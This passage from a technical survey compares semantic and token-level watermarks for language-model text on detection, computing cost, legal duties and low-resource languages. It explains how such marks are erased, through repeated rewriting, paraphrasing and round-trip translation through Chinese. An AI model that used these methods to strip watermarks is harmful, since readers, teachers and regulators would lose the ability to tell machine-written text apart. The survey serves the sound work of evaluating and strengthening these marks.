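All the tests above let the model write freely. Sun and colleagues also tested two tasks that constrain the content, long answers to questions and summaries of several news articles on the same subject, with 100 texts for each. These are the TPR@1% figures for Mistral-7B without any rewriting.

| Scheme | Web text | Long answers | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 78% | 21% |
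| SynthID-Text | 100% | 43% | 8% |
| SIR | 98% | 63% | 21% |
| SemStamp | 82% | 22% | 3% |
| k-SemStamp | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| SimMark | 71% | 26% | 6% |
| PMark | 99% | 85% | 86% |
| HammingMark | 98% | 95% | 91% |

SemStamp's detector caught three summaries in a hundred, hardly more than the one in a hundred it would flag by mistake.

A watermark can only use choices that the model has. If the articles report that a committee approved a budget on Friday, nearly every acceptable next sentence reports the same thing, and the embeddings of all the candidates fall in the same region. As in the extreme case described earlier, the sentence then provides no evidence of a watermark, whether or not that region is valid.

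The size of the effect follows from SemStamp's rule. The table is for the case where two of eight regions are valid, the program tries up to 100 candidates, and the sentences outside the most common region spread evenly over the other seven. It leaves out SemStamp's margin. The last column gives the expected z-score for ten sentences.

| Share of candidates in the most common region | Sentences that end up valid | z-score |
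|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (all regions equal) | 100% | 5.5 |
| 90% | 96% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 44% | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 27% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

Detection stays strong until the content is almost completely fixed, then drops sharply. The drop can come sooner in a real summary because the margin excludes many candidates and the program may give up before 100 tries.

Loosening the rule doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues let SemStamp accept half of the regions instead of a quarter, its detector identified 6% of marked texts. The detection rate was 9% for k-SemStamp after a similar change and 7% for SimMark with a much wider similarity range. Sun and colleagues suggest that a larger valid area often covers either nearly all of the plausible sentences, in which case passing is not evidence of a watermark, or nearly none of them.

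HammingMark avoids much of this because it accepts sentences close to the previous one, and the next sentence of a summary is usually close. Its program ran out of attempts on only 2.7% of summary sentences, so even a summary leaves some choice of emphasis and order. PMark picks the best of 64 candidates and can use even small differences among them. However, the sample is only 100 texts, and Sun and colleagues report no results for rewritten versions of these summaries or answers. For the detectors that already miss most of the unedited texts, rewriting has little room to lower detection rates further.

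### Can any watermark survive a determined rewriter?

In every test so far, one program rewrote the text once. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who rewrites the text repeatedly. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can erase it without seriously lowering the quality of the text, and they prove that under certain assumptions no strong watermark exists. The proof covers schemes with a secret key, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key or the scheme.

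The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the original prompt, and can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. It also assumes that a long enough series of these changes can turn any good response into any other. Such a series is a random walk that mixes, meaning that after enough steps, where it ends no longer depends on where it started.

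Given these assumptions, the argument is short. The walk begins at the marked text and passes only through good responses. Once it has mixed, the result is practically a random draw from all the good responses to that prompt. Such a draw has nothing to do with the secret key, so the detector should flag it no more often than it flags any text written without the key. If α is the false positive rate and d measures how far the walk still is from being fully mixed, then

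P(detector flags the final text) ≤ α + d

With an α of 1% and a d of 2%, the detector catches at most 3% of the texts. No detector can catch more without raising more false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the idea against three token-level watermarks, including the green list and Unigram, and removed all three with only minor loss of quality.

The proof also applies to marks on meaning, since it doesn't depend on where the mark is. But removing a mark on meaning forces the attacker to change the meaning. For example, there are countless good short stories about a lighthouse keeper, and a walk among them will change the plot, the characters and the ending. The attacker ends up with a different story that is still good and has no watermark, which is enough for someone who only needed a story.

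Someone who needs to preserve the text's meaning has to reject every rewrite that changes it, so the walk stays close to the original, and where it ends still depends on where it started. The last step of the proof then fails. A perfect semantic watermark would survive this kind of rewriting because every acceptable version would carry it. Real encoders are less exact, and a faithful paraphrase still moves the embedding, so even the better schemes lose some texts after a single rewrite.

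The mixing assumption is the most debatable. In a tightly reasoned essay, changing one claim may spoil the argument until several others change with it, so a series of small steps would have to pass through bad versions. Good responses could then form separate groups that the walk can't move between. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and the rewriters in the 2026 tests are already much better judges and editors than those of 2023.

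The usual reply is that a watermark can be useful without being strong. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule out what they call weak watermarks, which have to survive only a specified set of changes. In practice, the usefulness of a weak watermark depends on how many people will put more effort into removing it than it can withstand. Suppose that of 100 students who hand in machine-written essays, 70 paste the text unchanged, 25 have a chat model rewrite it once, and five keep going until no mark is left. At the detection rates for Mistral-7B and DeepSeek, a green list would catch about 78 of the 100 and HammingMark about 92.

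The tests may also overstate how easily an ordinary user could remove a mark. In all four comparisons, the chat model that did the rewriting was more capable than the model that wrote the text. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote text from a 7-billion-parameter model. A user who wants to keep the quality of a leading chatbot's text has no such rewriter. A rival company might offer an equally good model without a watermark, but then the user could have used that model from the start. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker's tools can be weaker than the model under attack, because judging and adjusting a text is easier than writing it. Sun and colleagues and Gumma and colleagues did test two small paraphrasers, Pegasus and Parrot, but they measured fluency only before the rewriting, so their results don't show how much quality such a user would lose.

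## What do the extra models cost in computation?

A provider has to run a watermark's extra models when it writes a text and again when somebody checks one, and it has to keep those models running for as long as it wants to read the watermarks in old texts. The green list adds almost no computation at any of these stages, because it needs only a hash function. Writing a semantic watermark can add as little as 1% to the running time or multiply the generator's work a hundredfold. Published figures also disagree, in one case by a factor of seven for the same scheme.

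### Editing a finished text

Substitution doesn't change the text generator, so all its extra computation comes from the models that find and test replacement words. Yoo and colleagues marked 1,000 sentences of film reviews in 81 minutes with ContextLS and in 4 minutes with their own anchored method, or about five seconds per sentence against a quarter of a second. ContextLS needed 1,994 passes through the infill model and the anchored method needed 94. ContextLS therefore made about 21 times as many passes and took about 20 times as long, so the infill model probably accounts for nearly all of the difference in time. ContextLS tests one word after another, each time with a longer stretch of the sentence, while the anchored method uses a parser to pick all its blanks before it calls the infill model.

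The gap widens when each blank has more candidate words. With four per blank, ContextLS needed 2,801 passes, while the anchored method still needed 94. ContextLS also hid a tenth as many bits at that setting, so it used about 300 times as many passes per hidden bit.

At these speeds, a novel of 8,000 sentences would take almost 11 hours with ContextLS and about half an hour with the anchored method. A publisher could accept either for one book. With the anchored method, the publisher could also store the numbered list of possible versions of each sentence and pick different entries to write each customer's identifier, so further copies would take almost no extra computation.

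*PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) also marks finished text, so it doesn't need access to the generator's scores. An encoder turns the whole text into an embedding, a secret table turns the embedding into a list of words, and a language model edits the text to work those words in. The detector computes the embedding again, looks up the list and checks how many of the words appear. Only the marking step uses the editing model. An editor that returns the whole text has to generate as many tokens as the original contained, plus the added words, so a 200-token answer requires generating more than 400 tokens in total. A company that uses a small model for its answers and a large one for the editing may pay more for the watermark than for the answer.

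### An encoder that keeps pace with the generator

SIR scores each next token using the meaning of the preceding text, so it has to run its encoder while the language model writes. Liu and colleagues timed 200 tokens of output on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. These are the times in seconds with the smaller of their two encoders.

| Generator | Unmarked | Encoder and generator in turn | Encoder and generator in parallel |
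|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 3.14 | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| OPT-2.7B | 4.10 | 6.87 | 4.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.76 | 7.23 | 5.81 |

Running the encoder and the generator in turn makes LLaMA-7B 26% slower. (The paper's text gives 40%, but its own timings show 36% even with the larger encoder.) Running them in parallel cuts the slowdown to 1%, or 3% with the larger encoder. This is possible because the encoder needs only the text so far, which is available when the generator starts on the next token. The small network that turns embeddings into scores takes negligible time.

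The timings are rough. The same encoder processes the same amount of text in every row, so it should add about the same time, yet it adds 1.84, 2.77 and 1.47 seconds. Running the encoder in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. It still occupies a processor that could be serving another user, which matters to a busy provider at least as much as the delay.

The encoder's work grows faster than the text. A BERT-type encoder processes words in both directions, so each new word changes its results for all the earlier ones and it has to start again from the beginning. If it runs before each of 200 tokens, it processes about 20,000 tokens. Reusing the scores for ten tokens, as Liu and colleagues allow, cuts this to about 1,900. With the same reuse, a 400-token answer takes 7,800, about four times as much. The work keeps growing faster than the text until the text reaches the longest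 input the encoder accepts.

The dual-embedding method of Schäfer and colleagues avoids this growth because its encoder processes only the last three tokens each time. The program can also compute all candidate token embeddings in advance. The method's two secret tables hold about 12 million numbers, or 47 megabytes at four bytes each, which is far smaller than a language model. In their tests, k-SemStamp took about twelve times as long to generate text as this method.

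### Paying for discarded sentences

k-SemStamp spends most of its extra time generating sentences that it then rejects. If a fraction *a* of the model's natural sentences satisfies a sentence-level rule, the program generates on average 1/*a* candidates for each one it keeps. SemStamp makes a quarter of its regions valid, so without the margin it should need an average of four candidates per sentence.

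Hou and colleagues measured an average of 5.26 candidates. The valid regions are a quarter of all regions, but they hold a quarter of the natural output only on average, and the hard cases add more candidates than the easy ones save. For example, if the valid regions hold 40% of the output half the time and 10% the other half, the average is still 25%, but the program needs 2.5 candidates in the easy cases and 10 in the hard ones, or 6.25 on average. Using many small regions reduces this variation. The average fell to 4.53 candidates with four hyperplanes, 4.26 with eight and 4.14 with 16, although the signatures became more fragile.

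The margin, which rejects sentences close to a boundary, adds the most computation. With it, SemStamp needed 13.8 candidates per sentence and ran 20.9 times slower than unmarked generation. The encoder and the restarts may explain why the slowdown exceeds the number of candidates. Alternatively, 20.9 may be a number of candidates rather than a slowdown, since the paper uses 5.26 for both. The k-SemStamp paper reports that the margin rejects 80.7% of candidates, which would raise the ideal four candidates to 20.7, close to 20.9.

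More recent figures for SemStamp are much higher. Sun and colleagues report how many candidates and tokens are generated for each sentence in the final text. They also measured natural acceptance, which can be used to calculate how many candidates a scheme should need.

| Scheme | Natural acceptance | Candidates implied | Candidates listed | Tokens generated per delivered sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
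| SemStamp | 4% | 25 | 99.3 | 1,694 |
| PMark (offline version) | – | – | 64 | 1,186 |
| k-SemStamp | 13% | 7.7 | 13.3 | 247 |
| SimMark | 34% | 2.9 | 8.1 | 187 |
| HammingMark | 58% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 42 |

A delivered sentence is about 17 to 23 tokens long, so even with HammingMark the generator writes more than twice as many tokens as the user receives. For a 200-token answer, SemStamp would generate close to 20,000 tokens.

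The figures Sun and colleagues list for SemStamp, k-SemStamp and SimMark match, to the decimal, those that Huo and colleagues had already published in the PMark paper. In that paper, the figures are tokens generated per delivered token, which is close to the number of candidates only if kept and discarded sentences are about equally long. It looks as if Sun and colleagues copied the figures instead of running the schemes again. If so, their headline claim, that HammingMark needs 72.8% fewer candidates than the next most efficient scheme, compares their own measurement with one from a different experiment. The natural acceptance rates, which they measured side by side, imply that HammingMark needs about 41% fewer candidates than SimMark.

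### Why SemStamp has two prices

Neither paper isolates the reason for the sevenfold increase from 13.8 candidates to 99.3. Hou and colleagues tested a small base model that wrote unusually short sentences. Huo and colleagues compared the schemes at an equal level of detectability, which may have forced SemStamp into a setting that needs more candidates. Their SemStamp results were also unstable. On book summaries, the detection rate after paraphrasing had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, probably because detection depends heavily on where three random hyperplanes fall.

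The choice of language model alone could produce a gap of this size. The table assumes that two of eight regions are valid, that sentences outside the most common region spread evenly over the other seven, and that the program keeps trying until it succeeds. The table leaves out the margin.

| Share of natural sentences in the most common region | Candidates if that region is valid | Candidates if it is not | Average |
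|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (all regions equal) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 35 | 26.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 70 | 52.8 |

The most common region is valid only a quarter of the time, so the third column contributes most to the average. SemStamp needs fairly little computation when the model spreads its probability over many continuations, and a great deal when the model strongly prefers one. If instruction training makes models favor a single continuation, schemes like SemStamp need more computation as chatbots become more predictable, and the original figure is too low for current ones.

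HammingMark's data clearly show that acceptance is uneven across contexts. If every context accepted 58% of candidates, 16 failures in a row would happen about once in a million sentences. They happened in 1.3% of sentences, and in 7.5% for a control version that used a plain similarity threshold with the same average acceptance. A minority of contexts, in which almost nothing passes, therefore use a large part of the candidate budget, and the average acceptance rate doesn't reveal this. Schäfer and colleagues found that k-SemStamp reached its limit of 100 candidates at 2.1% of sentence positions. Those positions alone add about two candidates per sentence to the average.

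### What a candidate buys

The rejected sentences are the source of the evidence, so a designer can't simply remove them. Sun and colleagues express the strength of a rule in bits:

λ = −log₂ a

A rule that half of natural sentences satisfy gives one bit of evidence per sentence, and a rule that a quarter satisfy gives two. The program needs 1/a candidates, or 2^λ, so each extra bit per sentence doubles the work. The next table shows how many sentences a detector needs before fewer than 1% of unmarked texts would pass every check, assuming that nobody has edited the text and that sentences are independent.

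| Natural acceptance | Evidence per sentence | Candidates per sentence | Sentences needed | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1/8 | 3 bits | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 1/64 | 6 bits | 64 | 2 | 128 |

Collecting a little evidence from each of many sentences takes much less computation than collecting a lot from each of a few. A long text can therefore be marked with little computation per sentence, while a three-sentence reply needs much more. The same pattern appears in HammingMark, which needed 1.3 candidates per sentence when five of eight bits had to match, 2.2 for six and 6.4 for seven. Going from six to seven nearly tripled the number of candidates and raised detection after DIPPER paraphrasing from 93% to 98%.

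PMark gets several bits from each sentence by halving its pool of candidates once per secret vector, so each added vector doubles the minimum pool. Three vectors need at least eight candidates. With that minimum, Huo and colleagues detected 98% of unedited book summaries from OPT-1.3B using the online version, which estimates the medians, but only 83% using the offline version. With 16 candidates and four vectors, the rates were 100% and 93%. An owner can therefore lower the default of 64 candidates, though these tests don't show how much robustness would be lost. In their own cost comparison, the online version generated 16.0 tokens per delivered token and the offline version 12.1.

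The older schemes also need little computation when their constraints are loosened. SemStamp and k-SemStamp needed about three candidates per sentence when half the regions were valid, and SimMark needed 1.6 with its wider similarity range. However, the detectors for these versions caught fewer than one in ten marked texts.

### Generating candidates side by side

Hou and colleagues suggest speeding up SemStamp by generating many candidates for a sentence at once, which is possible because they all continue the same text. The model processes the existing text once, then generates the candidates together, so the user waits about as long as it takes to generate one sentence instead of dozens.

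Batching doesn't reduce computation and usually increases it. A program that tries candidates one at a time stops at the first valid one, while a batch generates the unnecessary ones too. If every context accepted 58% of candidates, a batch of four would include a valid one 97% of the time, but the program would generate four candidates instead of an average of 1.7. At SemStamp's acceptance rate of 4%, a batch of 64 would include a valid candidate 93% of the time.

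Each running candidate also needs its own working memory. A server that holds 64 candidates for one user has less room for others, so the provider has to buy more machines or serve fewer people at a time. The method is viable for cloud servers with ample computing power, as Hou and colleagues say, but a busy provider has little to spare.

### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Chatbots normally show each word as the model writes it. Token-level watermarks, including SIR, don't interfere with this. A sentence-level scheme can't show any of a sentence until the model has finished it and it has passed the encoder's check, because a rejected sentence would otherwise appear on the screen and then vanish.

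Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and tries its candidates in turn. The tokens per delivered sentence in the table above then translate into these waits:

| Scheme | Wait for each sentence |
|---|---|
| Unmarked, shown whole | about 0.4 seconds |
| HammingMark | 0.8 seconds |
| k-SemStamp | 4.9 seconds |
| SemStamp | 34 seconds |

A person needs three or four seconds to read a sentence of this length, so HammingMark would stay ahead of the reader after a barely noticeable pause at the start. With k-SemStamp, the reader would repeatedly catch up and have to wait. Batching brings every scheme closer to 0.4 seconds but never below it. These delays don't matter when a program writes a report overnight or when software consumes the answer. PostMark is the least suited to live conversation because its encoder needs the complete text before editing can begin.

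### The cost of checking

Detection may take more computation than marking overall, because a detector has to process every text that someone submits, including those that people wrote. SemStamp, SimMark, HammingMark and the offline version of PMark need the encoder to process each sentence once, which takes little computation and can be done in large batches. SIR's detector has to recompute the scores for every position, but it can also batch that work because the whole text already exists. Detection for substitution schemes that carry a message repeats most of the work of marking, so reading a message with ContextLS is as slow as writing one.

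Detection with the online version of PMark takes far more computation, because the detector has to generate new candidates for every sentence. Sun and colleagues put the total at about D × L × N generated sentences, for D documents of L sentences each, with N candidates per sentence. A university that checks 1,000 essays of 50 sentences with 64 candidates per sentence would generate 3.2 million sentences, or roughly 59 million tokens, to examine essays that contain fewer than one million tokens. The offline version would need 50,000 runs of a small encoder. An independent checker using the online version would also have to host the original language model or send every text to the company that owns it.

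### Keeping old models alive

A detector needs the same encoder that was used to embed the mark, so a provider that upgrades its encoder has to store every old version and run each suspect text through all of them. Each version also adds false alarms. With five encoders and a 1% false positive rate for each, up to about 5% of unmarked texts would trigger at least one. Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.2% per encoder, which makes all the marks harder to detect. A company that calls another firm's encoder also risks the firm retiring it.

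In the online version of PMark, this requirement also applies to the generator, because the medians depend on the generator's version and settings. A generator is far larger than an encoder, and providers replace their chatbots' models several times a year.

Because SemStamp's encoder and hyperplanes are private, only the owner or someone the owner trusts can run the detector. If the secrets leaked, SIR's owner would have to train a new network, while HammingMark and the dual-embedding method would need only new random tables, which a program can generate from a new key in moments. Schäfer and colleagues used a fast random-number generator that isn't cryptographically secure, so a commercial version would need a secure one, which would add little computation.

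The anchored method and k-SemStamp also need new training for each kind of text. The anchored method's infill model took 100 rounds of training per collection. The detection threshold of HammingMark, a semantic scheme, stayed almost constant across the collections that Sun and colleagues tested, while the thresholds of green-list schemes varied by more than 30%. An owner who can trust one threshold doesn't have to collect human-written text for every new use.

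### What providers chose, and what the law asks

SynthID-Text, the watermark used in Gemini and Claude, needs no extra model. Dathathri, See and colleagues reported in *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (*Nature*, 2024) that it added less than 1% to the time per token. They also made it work with speculative sampling, a shortcut in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Losing that shortcut would have slowed generation much more than computing the watermark does.

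For a provider that needs 100 processors to write unmarked answers, SynthID-Text requires at most one more and HammingMark about 120 more. This comparison overstates the difference when prompts are long, because all the candidates share the work of processing the prompt. Even so, a provider would have to value survival after rewriting very highly to accept HammingMark's extra computation, and the leading companies have many other uses for scarce processors.

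European law leaves room for that choice. The marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply to new systems in August 2026. Providers' technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the limitations of each type of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The article sets no minimum survival rate after paraphrasing and no maximum cost.

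A provider could therefore argue that doubling its computation so that the watermark survives a rewrite is disproportionate, but hardly that marking text at all takes too much computation, since SynthID-Text is available at under 1%. The duty also covers the company whose chatbot does the rewriting, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. If that company complies, the rewritten text carries a new mark, so the survival of the first one matters less for telling that a machine was involved. It still matters for identifying which machine, and for rewriters that run on a user's own computer with the watermark switched off.

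## Why do these watermarks weaken in languages with few resources?

In a language where nobody has trained a good sentence encoder, a provider can't make up for the lack by buying more processors. Researchers built and tested most semantic watermarks in English, where every tool they need is free to download. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has counted more than 3,000 AI-generated sites publishing across 16 languages, a figure cited in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026).

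### What each family needs from a language

| Family | Tools it needs in the language | Evidence that it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Synonym dictionary or infill model, a model that compares meanings, often a part-of-speech tagger | Inferred from missing tools |
| Anchored substitution | Infill model, plus a name recogniser and keyword extractor or a parser | Inferred from missing tools |
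| Steering by the preceding text (SIR) | Sentence encoder | Measured after translation into four major languages |
| X-SIR, the multilingual version of SIR | Sentence encoder, bilingual dictionary, tokenizer that keeps words whole | Measured after translation into more than 20 languages, and in text written directly in 11 |
| Sentence-level marks | Sentence splitter, sentence encoder, often paraphrases to train it | Measured after translation into German and French, otherwise inferred |

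Grammar, as well as the tools, can make substitution difficult. A Spanish writer who replaces the masculine "presupuesto" (budget) with a feminine synonym must also change the article and any adjectives, so one hidden bit can force several edits. Yoo and colleagues' parser-based method also favours words such as the "there" in "there is", which many languages lack.

Sentence-level watermarks depend on finding where sentences end. Gumma and colleagues built and tested SemField only for English, and they warn that it may not suit languages without clear sentence boundaries, such as Chinese. Chinese has a full stop, but writers often use commas where English writers would start a new sentence. Thai normally has no full stop. A splitter that divides a text differently after an edit would damage the watermark much as merging sentences does.

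Schemes that have a language model rewrite a finished text depend on how well that model writes the language. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Wikipedia paragraphs. With a strong mark, the rewritten text lost more of the original meaning in Spanish, French and Russian than in English. Llama's training text was mostly English, so it may have had fewer good alternatives in the other languages. The encoder that scored the meaning may also be less accurate outside English, so the true gap could be smaller.

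Even a watermark that doesn't depend on meaning can need language tools. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that uses parts of speech to estimate how much choice the grammar leaves for the next word, and marks more strongly where there is more choice. The scheme had an AUC of 0.996 across six languages, but each language needs a part-of-speech tagger and a collection of text to learn the patterns from.

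### Sentence encoders outside English

Both SIR's successors and the sentence-level schemes depend on an encoder that gives paraphrases similar embeddings. Gunjal, Khemnar and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity*, tested 13 encoders in ten South Asian languages. They used Google Translate to translate 1,500 pairs of English sentences that people had scored for similarity, then measured how closely each encoder's cosine similarities correlated with the human scores, with 1 being perfect agreement. One encoder was a multilingual version of MPNet, apparently the same model that X-SIR and the dual-embedding method use. The table compares it with IndicSBERT, which was trained further on sentence pairs in Indian languages.

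| Language | Multilingual MPNet | IndicSBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| Marathi | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Tamil | 0.721 | 0.845 |
| Bengali | 0.708 | 0.851 |
| Kannada | 0.694 | 0.843 |

According to *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025), the multilingual model's developers trained it on translated sentence pairs to reproduce the embeddings of an English encoder. The model therefore has less to learn from in languages with few translated sentences, which may explain why Bengali and Kannada trail Hindi. IndicSBERT's nearly level scores suggest that suitable training data can close the gap.

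The figures probably understate the quality of some encoders, because Google Translate can change a sentence's meaning while the human score stays the same. On a separate set of Marathi sentences that people had scored in Marathi, the multilingual model reached 0.881.

For African languages, *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) provides tests covering 59 languages. In one task, an encoder must match sentences with their translations, which requires giving both similar embeddings. Across nine languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, the small EmbeddingGemma scored 12.2 out of 100, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen encoder scored 58.3, and the far smaller mE5-large-instruct scored 91.4. An owner who chose an encoder by its size or its English results could end up with one that barely works in Yoruba.

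Uemura and colleagues then adapted mE5-large-instruct to the nine languages. They translated two collections of English sentence pairs with a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model, discarded the translations that a quality checker for African languages scored below 0.75, and trained on the rest. The model's average score across all tasks rose from 61.3 to 62.4, but its score on semantic similarity, the ability closest to what a watermark needs, fell from 64.8 to 63.7. This method also requires a translator and a quality checker that already cover the language.

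Neither study tested a watermark, so the loss of detection is an inference. By the earlier arithmetic for SemStamp, if an encoder put paraphrases at a cosine similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the share of signatures that survive would fall from 63% to about half. The tests of sentence-level schemes in earlier sections all started from English text, so we don't know how much detection a Yoruba version would lose.

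### One colour for a word and its translations

Researchers have directly measured how translation affects these watermarks. Translation replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so a semantic watermark should handle it well.

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an easy attack. Someone who wants an English answer translates the question into Chinese, lets the chatbot reply in Chinese, and translates the reply into English. On text from Baichuan-7B, a Chinese-English model, this cut the green list's detection AUC to 0.61 and SIR's to 0.67. The attack did not reduce quality, and with the green list in use, its summaries overlapped more with the reference summaries than direct English answers did, apparently because the model writes better in Chinese.

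For a translated word to count as green, two things must hold. The word must have the same colour as the original word, and the detector must recover the same list at that point in the text. SIR already comes close to meeting the condition on lists if its English-only encoder is replaced by a multilingual one, because a Chinese passage and its English translation then have similar embeddings. It does nothing about the colours of the words themselves. X-SIR adds that part:

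1. Treat every token in the model's vocabulary as a separate point.
2. Go through a dictionary that covers several languages. Whenever both words of an entry are single tokens, draw a link between them.
3. Put all tokens that are connected, directly or through other tokens, into one group.
4. Have SIR's network produce one score per group, which every token in the group receives.

If the dictionary links "house" to the French "maison" and to the German "Haus", all three get the same color, green or red, even without a French-German entry. Chains of links can also join words with different meanings. "Bank" translates into French as "banque" (for money) and "rive" (of a river), so "banque" and "rive" end up in one group. This doesn't harm detection, but large groups leave the watermark fewer independent choices.

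He and colleagues used a dictionary of English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. When they translated marked English text into Chinese or Japanese, or ran the attack through Chinese, X-SIR's AUC was on average 0.221 higher than SIR's and its true positive rate 44.8 percentage points higher. These true positive rates were probably measured at a lenient 10% false positive rate, like the paper's other detection rates. In French and German, scores before and after translation were better correlated with X-SIR than with SIR, but the mark weakened just as much. The researchers attribute this to Baichuan's vocabulary, which covers French and German less well than Chinese and Japanese.

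The direction of translation also matters. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested X-SIR and three token-level schemes in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. X-SIR's mark was easier to detect after translation into English than out of it. They also found that X-SIR groups similar words together more consistently in English than in other languages. Their attack tests used only 100 texts each, so small differences between languages are unreliable, but a larger study found the same asymmetry.

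### Seventeen languages

Mohamed and Gubri (2025) report that study in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* They extended X-SIR's dictionary to 17 languages, had the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 model write watermarked English texts, and translated them into each language with Google Translate. They also built X-KGW, an ordinary green list that colours word groups like X-SIR's instead of single tokens. The table gives averages.

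| Languages | X-SIR AUC | X-SIR TPR@1% | X-KGW AUC | X-KGW TPR@1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (such as French, German) | 0.786 | 15.8% | 0.792 | 31.1% |
| Medium-resource (such as Russian, Hindi) | 0.721 | 12.6% | 0.753 | 26.0% |
| Low-resource (such as Bengali, Hebrew) | 0.689 | 10.9% | 0.739 | 22.4% |

X-SIR did worst in Tamil, with an AUC of 0.560 and a TPR@1% of 4.9%. But it also missed about five in six texts in French and German, so the watermark was weak in every language and weaker still in those with few resources.

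Mohamed and Gubri sorted the languages by the dictionaries available in one collection, MUSE, so their "low-resource" label means a small dictionary to and from English and none to other languages. That puts Vietnamese and Ukrainian in the lowest group, although plenty of digital text exists in both. Nemecek and colleagues list Vietnamese in the second-highest tier of a widely used ranking of language resources. X-SIR did better in Vietnamese (0.762) than in "medium-resource" Japanese (0.679).

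Adding a language to the dictionary didn't help much either. Mohamed and Gubri removed one of X-SIR's original five languages at a time. Including a language changed the AUC for translations into it by an average of about +0.01 on Aya-23 and −0.03 on Llama-3.2-1B. If the word groups accounted for most of the watermark's ability to survive translation, leaving a language out should have lowered the AUC far more.

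Detection worked better on text translated in the other direction. When Aya-23 wrote the marked text in Tamil and Google Translate turned it into English, X-SIR's AUC was 0.819 and its TPR@1% was 40.5%, which fits what Al Ghanim and colleagues observed.

### Words in pieces

Mohamed and Gubri trace the weakness to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its designers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the letter sequences that occur most often in the training text. Common English words become single tokens, but Hebrew and Tamil words appear much less often in that text, so they usually stay split into several tokens.

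X-SIR can link two words only if each is a single token. Even in the best-covered languages, at most a few percent of dictionary words meet this condition, and in Hebrew only 0.13% do. The other words are left out of the groups, and their fragments get random colours. He and colleagues had anticipated this problem. In a language with no whole-word tokens, X-KGW becomes a plain green list.

Across the three models that Mohamed and Gubri tested, languages with more whole words in the vocabulary had higher AUCs. The languages also differ in script, distance from English and how well Google Translate handles them, so the correlation supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

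Fragments cause another problem, which affects green lists too. A Tamil letter takes up three bytes in a computer's memory, and a tokenizer may split it into pieces that recur in many other letters. With the tokenizer of Llama 3, a single token made up 21.5% of all the tokens in Mohamed and Gubri's Tamil texts. Suppose a fixed green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary and happens to include that token. In unmarked Tamil, the expected green share is

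0.215 + 0.785 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41

instead of 0.25, and a 200-token text gets a z-score of about 5.3, well above the usual threshold of 4. If the token is red, the same text gets about −1.8, and a real mark would have to make up the difference first. Changing the list at every position softens the effect, but common pairs of fragments still recur.

A skewed baseline probably explains some odd results in the same paper. On Llama-3.2-1B, the plain green list had an AUC of 0.877 after translation into Tamil but 0.655 after translation into French, and X-SIR's detector caught 50.9% of the Bengali translations but only 8.5% of the French ones. A mark in English surviving translation into Tamil better than into French is implausible. The scores could look this way if the unmarked comparison texts had not gone through the same translation. Some of the low-resource figures may therefore be too high and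 others too low, so the figures for individual languages are less reliable than the downward trend.

### Vectors in place of a dictionary

Dual-Embedding Watermarking scores each candidate token by its embedding. Because a word and its translation tend to have similar embeddings, the method doesn't need word groups. Schäfer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate 200-token English texts generated by Llama-3.2-3B into German and French.

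| Scheme | German, TPR@1% | German, TPR at 5% | French, TPR@1% | French, TPR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Embedding, δ = 2.5 | 52.1% | 90.4% | 29.9% | 75.4% |
| X-SIR | 29.3% | 56.8% | 21.3% | 48.4% |
| SIR | 21.1% | 50.5% | 18.0% | 46.9% |
| Green list hashed on three tokens | 2.7% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 2.3% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% |

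X-SIR's advantage over SIR is only three to eight points at the strict threshold. He and colleagues found a much larger advantage in Chinese and Japanese, using a model whose vocabulary suited both languages. The dual-embedding method did best, and this is the only test in which giving similar words similar scores clearly helped. With a δ of 2, the full method detected 43.8% of the German translations at the strict threshold. Detection fell to 4.3% when Schäfer and colleagues shuffled the token embeddings and to 0.5% when they scrambled the context instead, so the method needs both the meaning of the words and the meaning of their context to survive translation.

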